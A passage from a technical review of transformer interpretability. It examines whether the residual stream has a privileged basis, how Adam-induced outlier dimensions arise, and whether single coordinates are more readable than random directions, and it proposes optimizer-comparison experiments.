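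The Qwen experiments can't settle this because they report the largest activation rather than kurtosis. A better test would train the same model with AdamW and with SOAP, each with and without GatedNorm, and measure both kurtosis and the correlation between tokens. Every normalization should have a single gain shared by all coordinates, and GatedNorm should use one gate per token, which Qiu and colleagues found reduces outliers about as much as a separate gate for each coordinate. If the distinction is right, GatedNorm should mainly lower the correlation between tokens, while SOAP should lower kurtosis even when that correlation stays high.

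## What the finding means for the "no privileged basis" claim and for reading single coordinates

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues concluded from the freedom to rotate a transformer's weights that the residual stream has no privileged basis and that it makes little sense to treat its single coordinates as neurons. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues made the stronger claim that there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to have any particular meaning, or any significant property at all. The stronger claim covers all three senses of "privileged basis", and the evidence supports a different answer for each.

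### The 2021 claim today

The "no privileged basis" claim is correct about the architecture as long as each normalization has a single gain or an analyst first folds its gains into the weights. Gains on layer outputs and functions such as Dynamic Tanh break the rotational symmetry, and folding can't restore it. Outlier dimensions don't break it, since QuaRot can rotate trained models that have strong outliers without changing their full-precision predictions.

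In the statistical sense, the "no privileged basis" claim is false for most transformers trained with Adam, but not for all transformers. The model that Park and colleagues trained with Muon and a modified architecture had an almost Gaussian kurtosis.

As a claim about meaning, "no privileged basis" is nearly right but slightly too strong. There is little evidence that outlier dimensions represent identifiable properties of the text, but ordinary coordinates seem to match such properties a little better than random directions do.

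The TinyStories comparison concludes that the theory of the architecture is sound but leaves out training. This is right about the rotation theorem. But interpretability researchers relied most on the theory's advice not to treat coordinates as neurons. That advice was about trained models, so it also required training to treat all rotations alike, which Adam does not do.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed the residual stream, along with word embeddings, as an example of a representation without a privileged basis. They argued that it only makes sense to ask whether a coordinate is interpretable if the basis is privileged. Adam gives the residual stream's stored axes unusual statistics, so the question now makes sense there, but those statistics alone don't show whether any coordinate is interpretable.

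### From large values to meaning

At the start of their 2023 study, Elhage and colleagues separated the question of what outlier dimensions represent from the question of why they lie along coordinates. Comparisons of optimizers address only the alignment. An argument that outlier dimensions are meaningful units needs three steps:

1. A few coordinates have unusual statistics.
2. The model's predictions depend on these coordinates.
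3. If the predictions depend on a coordinate, it represents something about the text.

The evidence for unusual statistics is strong, but it concerns very few coordinates, such as 10 of the 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B.

The dependence is also well established, since setting outlier dimensions to zero severely damaged the models that Dettmers and colleagues tested. But setting a coordinate to zero also changes how normalization scales the others. In the earlier example, a stream has 1,024 coordinates, with one fixed at 30 and the others having a typical size of 1. The root mean square is 1.37 with the outlier and 1 without it, so removing the outlier makes every other value 37 percent larger after normalization than it was during training. The predictions could become much worse even though the deleted coordinate was constant and carried no information about the text.

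A fairer test would replace each outlier coordinate with its average value. Sun and colleagues found that doing this to massive activations left LLaMA2-7B's predictions intact.

The weakest step is inferring that a coordinate has meaning because it affects the model. A model can depend on a constant, as in Qiu and colleagues' rescaling account. The same coordinates stand out for nearly every input, which fits a constant better than a signal about the text.

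The 2023 models with independent rotations also weaken the case for reading single coordinates. They learned as well as the baseline with almost no alignment to the coordinate axes, so a transformer doesn't need to keep particular information in single coordinates. Still, an Adam-trained model could have readable coordinates, even if it could have learned equally well without them.

A large, stable value doesn't make a coordinate meaningless either. If a coordinate always lies between −32 and −28, its average doesn't depend on the current text, but its exact value within that range might.

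### Coordinate 275

One such coordinate formed in a GPT-2-scale model with 768 coordinates. Coordinate 275 became strongly negative on average during the first 600 training steps, while the loss fell from 10.8 to 3.6. If the whole length of the final stream vector lies in the negative direction of this coordinate, the model predicts each token at roughly its overall frequency in the training text, which is a sensible guess when it knows nothing about the context. An MLP neuron that responds to a specific fact can make the value less negative, and one that responds to ambiguous text can make it more negative, so the coordinate works as a measure of uncertainty.

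The role of coordinate 275 began with the random initial embedding of the word "the", which makes up 3.4 percent of the training tokens. The largest entry of that embedding by magnitude was −3.72, in coordinate 275, and it pulled the coordinate's average value to −0.22. At the first training step, the output weights of tokens that often follow "the" also moved in the negative direction. Those tokens are common too, so at the next step the MLP neurons tended to push the coordinate further down. After that step, the coordinate was more negative in 98 percent of cases.

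Coordinate 275 is the best example of a readable coordinate in the residual stream, but it shares its meaning with coordinates 360 and 573. The direction that best reproduces the token frequencies puts about half of its weight on coordinate 275 and about a quarter on each of the other two. Its loss against the true frequencies is 7.73, compared with 7.66 for a perfect match and 10.8 for equal probabilities across all tokens. The three coordinates also differ slightly, as coordinate 360 favours tokens that begin a document and coordinate 573 favours tokens from the middle of a word.

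The role may also depend on the model's unusual lack of a learned offset for each token's output score. Such offsets could store the token frequencies directly, making it less necessary for the stream to represent them.

The feedback can concentrate in just three coordinates only if something treats the coordinates separately, such as Adam's step sizes. If the embeddings start as Gaussian vectors with entries of typical size 1, coordinate 275 initially holds only about 2 percent of the squared length of the vector for "the". With an equivariant optimizer, the same feedback would strengthen a direction that involves all 768 coordinates.

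### Autoencoder features that follow outliers

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for meaning. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, a stream vector x becomes a list of feature strengths c, from which the network reconstructs x:

- c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a direction called a feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time. Many of the features have a clear meaning. For instance, one is active only at apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of the token "s".

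The TinyStories comparison mentions early evidence that such features line up with outlier dimensions, but gives no figures. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues searched for features that respond to an apostrophe in a sample sentence, the most active one was an outlier dimension feature.

An autoencoder feature that aligns with an outlier coordinate is weak evidence that the coordinate has meaning, because the training objective would produce that alignment even if it had none. In the example with one coordinate fixed at 30, that coordinate accounts for 47 percent of the stream's squared length. An autoencoder that failed to reconstruct it would have a very large error, so it has to represent the outlier, whatever the outlier stands for. A better test would subtract each coordinate's average before training the autoencoder, then check whether a feature along the outlier dimension still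 forms and whether its strength varies with something identifiable in the text.

### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

In a 2026 post, Guda argues for a kind of privilege that depends on the content of the text. The underlying study, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It starts from the row of the unembedding matrix for the token the model is about to predict, which Guda calls the prediction direction.

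For each prompt, Guda removes the part of the stream vector that lies along this direction. Guda then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the remaining vectors vary most across prompts, and groups these directions by variance. For short questions, the highest-variance group had an effective size of about 4 dimensions in ten instruction-tuned models, regardless of the stream's width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. For more varied story openings, the effective size was about 14.

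To see what the groups do, Guda had the ten models continue 80 story openings and applied a fixed random rotation within one group at every generated token, about 70 percent of the way through the model.

| Rotated directions | Average position of first changed token | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 1.2 | 42.3% |
| Next highest | 5.6 | 8.8% |
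| Next after these | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| Random group of 12 | 22.9 | 1.5% |

Rotating the highest-variance group changed the first token in 64 percent of cases. In one example, Llama 8B first commented on the request instead of immediately continuing a story about a spacecraft. Rotating the next group left the first 31 tokens of the same story unchanged but altered some later details.

None of these directions is a coordinate. The prediction direction changes whenever the predicted token changes, and principal component analysis finds the same directions whichever axes describe the stream. Rotating the entire model would not change the angles, effective sizes or typical effects of the interventions. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against the 2021 claim. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* contrasts its moving reference direction with the fixed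 axes that Elhage and colleagues studied.

It is also uncertain how special the prediction direction is. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance, which Guda finds striking, but chance would also produce a nearly right angle. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from any single axis and about 87 degrees from a group of 12. Guda has not tested whether a different reference, such as the second most likely token, would give the same ordering.

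The comparison with random directions has another weakness. A random group contains much less of the variation between prompts, so rotating it probably disturbs the stream less. The timing of the changes could therefore partly reflect the size of the disturbance. Guda acknowledges that this control is imperfect.

### Are ordinary coordinates more readable than random directions?

Outlier dimensions are a tiny minority, so the value of reading single coordinates depends mostly on the ordinary ones. A convincing example is not enough to justify reading one of them on its own, because random directions can produce convincing examples too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that, in image networks, the images that most strongly activated a random direction had as clear a common theme as those that most strongly activated a single unit.

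*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a more objective test, which counts how many units match labelled visual concepts, then rotates the representation and counts again. The rotation preserves all information, so any change in the count must be due to the axes. In a layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the count fell as the rotation increased. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applied the test to image networks with no activation function on their residual outputs, which makes those outputs more like a transformer's residual stream. The count stayed constant under rotation in a modified ResNet-50 and increased in a ConvNeXt.

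The first comparisons in language models also found no advantage for coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found a pattern for 80 percent of 25 coordinates, 82 percent of 33 random directions and 14 percent of 29 random sets of sentences. The experiment tested too few directions to rule out a true difference of about 20 percentage points either way.

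Cunningham and colleagues automatically scored directions in small Pythia models. GPT-4 described each direction from text that activated it, GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Coordinates scored no better than random directions, while autoencoder features scored much better than both in the early layers. In their example, the coordinate that responded most to apostrophes also responded to many other tokens, mainly at moderate and low values.

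Automated interpretability scores may be too insensitive to settle the matter. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models and on randomized versions of them. A score that barely separates a trained model from a random one could easily miss a small difference between two sets of axes in the same model.

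### A small but consistent advantage

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), the most direct comparison so far, did find a difference between the original coordinates and randomly rotated ones. The study compared the coordinates of 12 language models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, with three kinds of target: the coordinates of another language model, the activity of small regions of the human brain during reading, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, de Varda and colleagues found the single coordinate with the strongest correlation on one set of examples and measured the correlation again on new examples. They then repeated the procedure after random rotations of the stream.

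| Target | Correlation gained by using stored coordinates | Comparisons with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Membership of a category | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
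| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The gains are small. Matched with another language model, for example, the stored coordinates reached an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. But the effect is very consistent in direction, and it also appeared in Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use attention.

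The stored coordinates were much worse than the best possible axes. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic tasks together reached correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. The tasks involve only 23 properties and the models have hundreds of coordinates or more, so one rotation can give every property its own axis, which makes the high correlations less surprising. But the gap shows that the usual training methods don't give each property its own coordinate. Fitting a direction is a much better way to find where a model represents a known property than searching through the coordinates.

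### Could outliers explain the advantage?

De Varda and colleagues left out the first token and some final tokens because those tokens' extreme activations inflated the results. However, they did not remove outlier dimensions, and no other published comparison appears to have done so. Part of the advantage may therefore come from these dimensions.

A rotation can make ordinary coordinates look less readable by mixing an outlier into them. Suppose one of 1,024 coordinates has a standard deviation across sentences 13 times that of the others. A random rotation spreads its variation over all axes and adds about 17 percent to the variance of each. Correlations with anything unrelated to the outlier then fall by about 7 percent, close to the 8 percent drop in the comparison between language models. Standardizing each coordinate before the rotation prevents this. De Varda and colleagues standardize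 the coordinates, and the order of their description suggests they do so before rotating.

Even after standardizing, a few outlier coordinates could produce most of the advantage, because the matching procedure can pair many targets with the same coordinate. Reporting how often each coordinate is the best match, and repeating the test without the outliers, would show whether they do.

The timing suggests that outliers do not fully explain the advantage of the stored coordinates. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five model sizes. The advantage was about 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000, but in Pythia-410m the three coordinates with the largest activations were already in place by about step 4,000. This evidence is only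 suggestive, because existing outliers can keep growing late in training.

De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to predict each linguistic property from all coordinates together. A few coordinates in the stored axes had much larger weights than the rest. Random rotations spread the weights more evenly in every model. So the information about a property is somewhat concentrated in a few stored coordinates, although a coordinate can contribute to many properties.

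De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as a possible cause. Neurons inside an MLP layer have a privileged basis in the architectural sense, and separately trained models can develop similar neurons. If Adam makes a stream coordinate receive most of its input from a few such neurons, the coordinate could respond to the same things they do. The paper did not test this explanation or compare optimizers.

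### A decisive experiment

Existing studies either change the optimizer and measure kurtosis, or measure readability without changing the optimizer. A decisive experiment would change the optimizer and measure readability. Researchers would train several models on the same data to the same loss, using a single gain in each normalization and the embedding projections that Park and colleagues introduced. The models would differ only in how training treats the axes. The last column of the table gives the expected result if Adam makes ordinary coordinates readable.

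| Training | Axes that training favours | Are stored coordinates more readable than random directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | the stored coordinates | slightly |
| Adam, one rotation shared by all layers | the axes in which the layers work | no, but the layers' axes are |
| Adam, a separate rotation for each read and write | different axes in each layer | no |
| Muon | none | no |

For Muon, the expected result follows from the symmetry argument alone, without any theory of how models represent meaning. If every rotated copy of the trained model is equally likely, no measure can score the stored coordinates higher on average than any other rotation of them. The model with a shared rotation checks that the test works, because its layers should have the same readable axes as the ordinary Adam model, but turned by a known rotation.

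Scoring would follow *Network Dissection* and use labelled properties of text, since automated descriptions may not be sensitive enough. The researchers would drop the first token and standardize the coordinates before rotating. They would run every test with and without the outlier dimensions, and repeat it on untrained models to measure how high the scores are by chance.

The experiment would also have to be large. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions of each kind. If scores typically vary by 0.2 from one direction to the next, reliably detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes about 1,600 of each. A null result from 150 therefore does not rule out an advantage as small as the one de Varda and colleagues found. The experiment would also need several training runs per optimizer, because directions within one model are not independent.

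If the advantage appeared only with Adam and survived the removal of outliers, Adam would be the source of some of the meaning in single coordinates as well as their unusual sizes. If the advantage disappeared when the outliers were removed, ordinary coordinates would be as arbitrary as Elhage and colleagues thought in 2021. An equally large advantage with Muon would point to a cause other than the optimizer, such as rounding, or to an error in the test.

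A version that needs less compute could use the two 1.4-billion-parameter models from Park and colleagues, one trained with Adam and the other with the full recipe. The models also differ in architecture, so a difference in readability could not be attributed to the optimizer alone. But if the model with near-Gaussian kurtosis had coordinates as readable as the Adam model's, outliers and readable coordinates would need to have separate causes.
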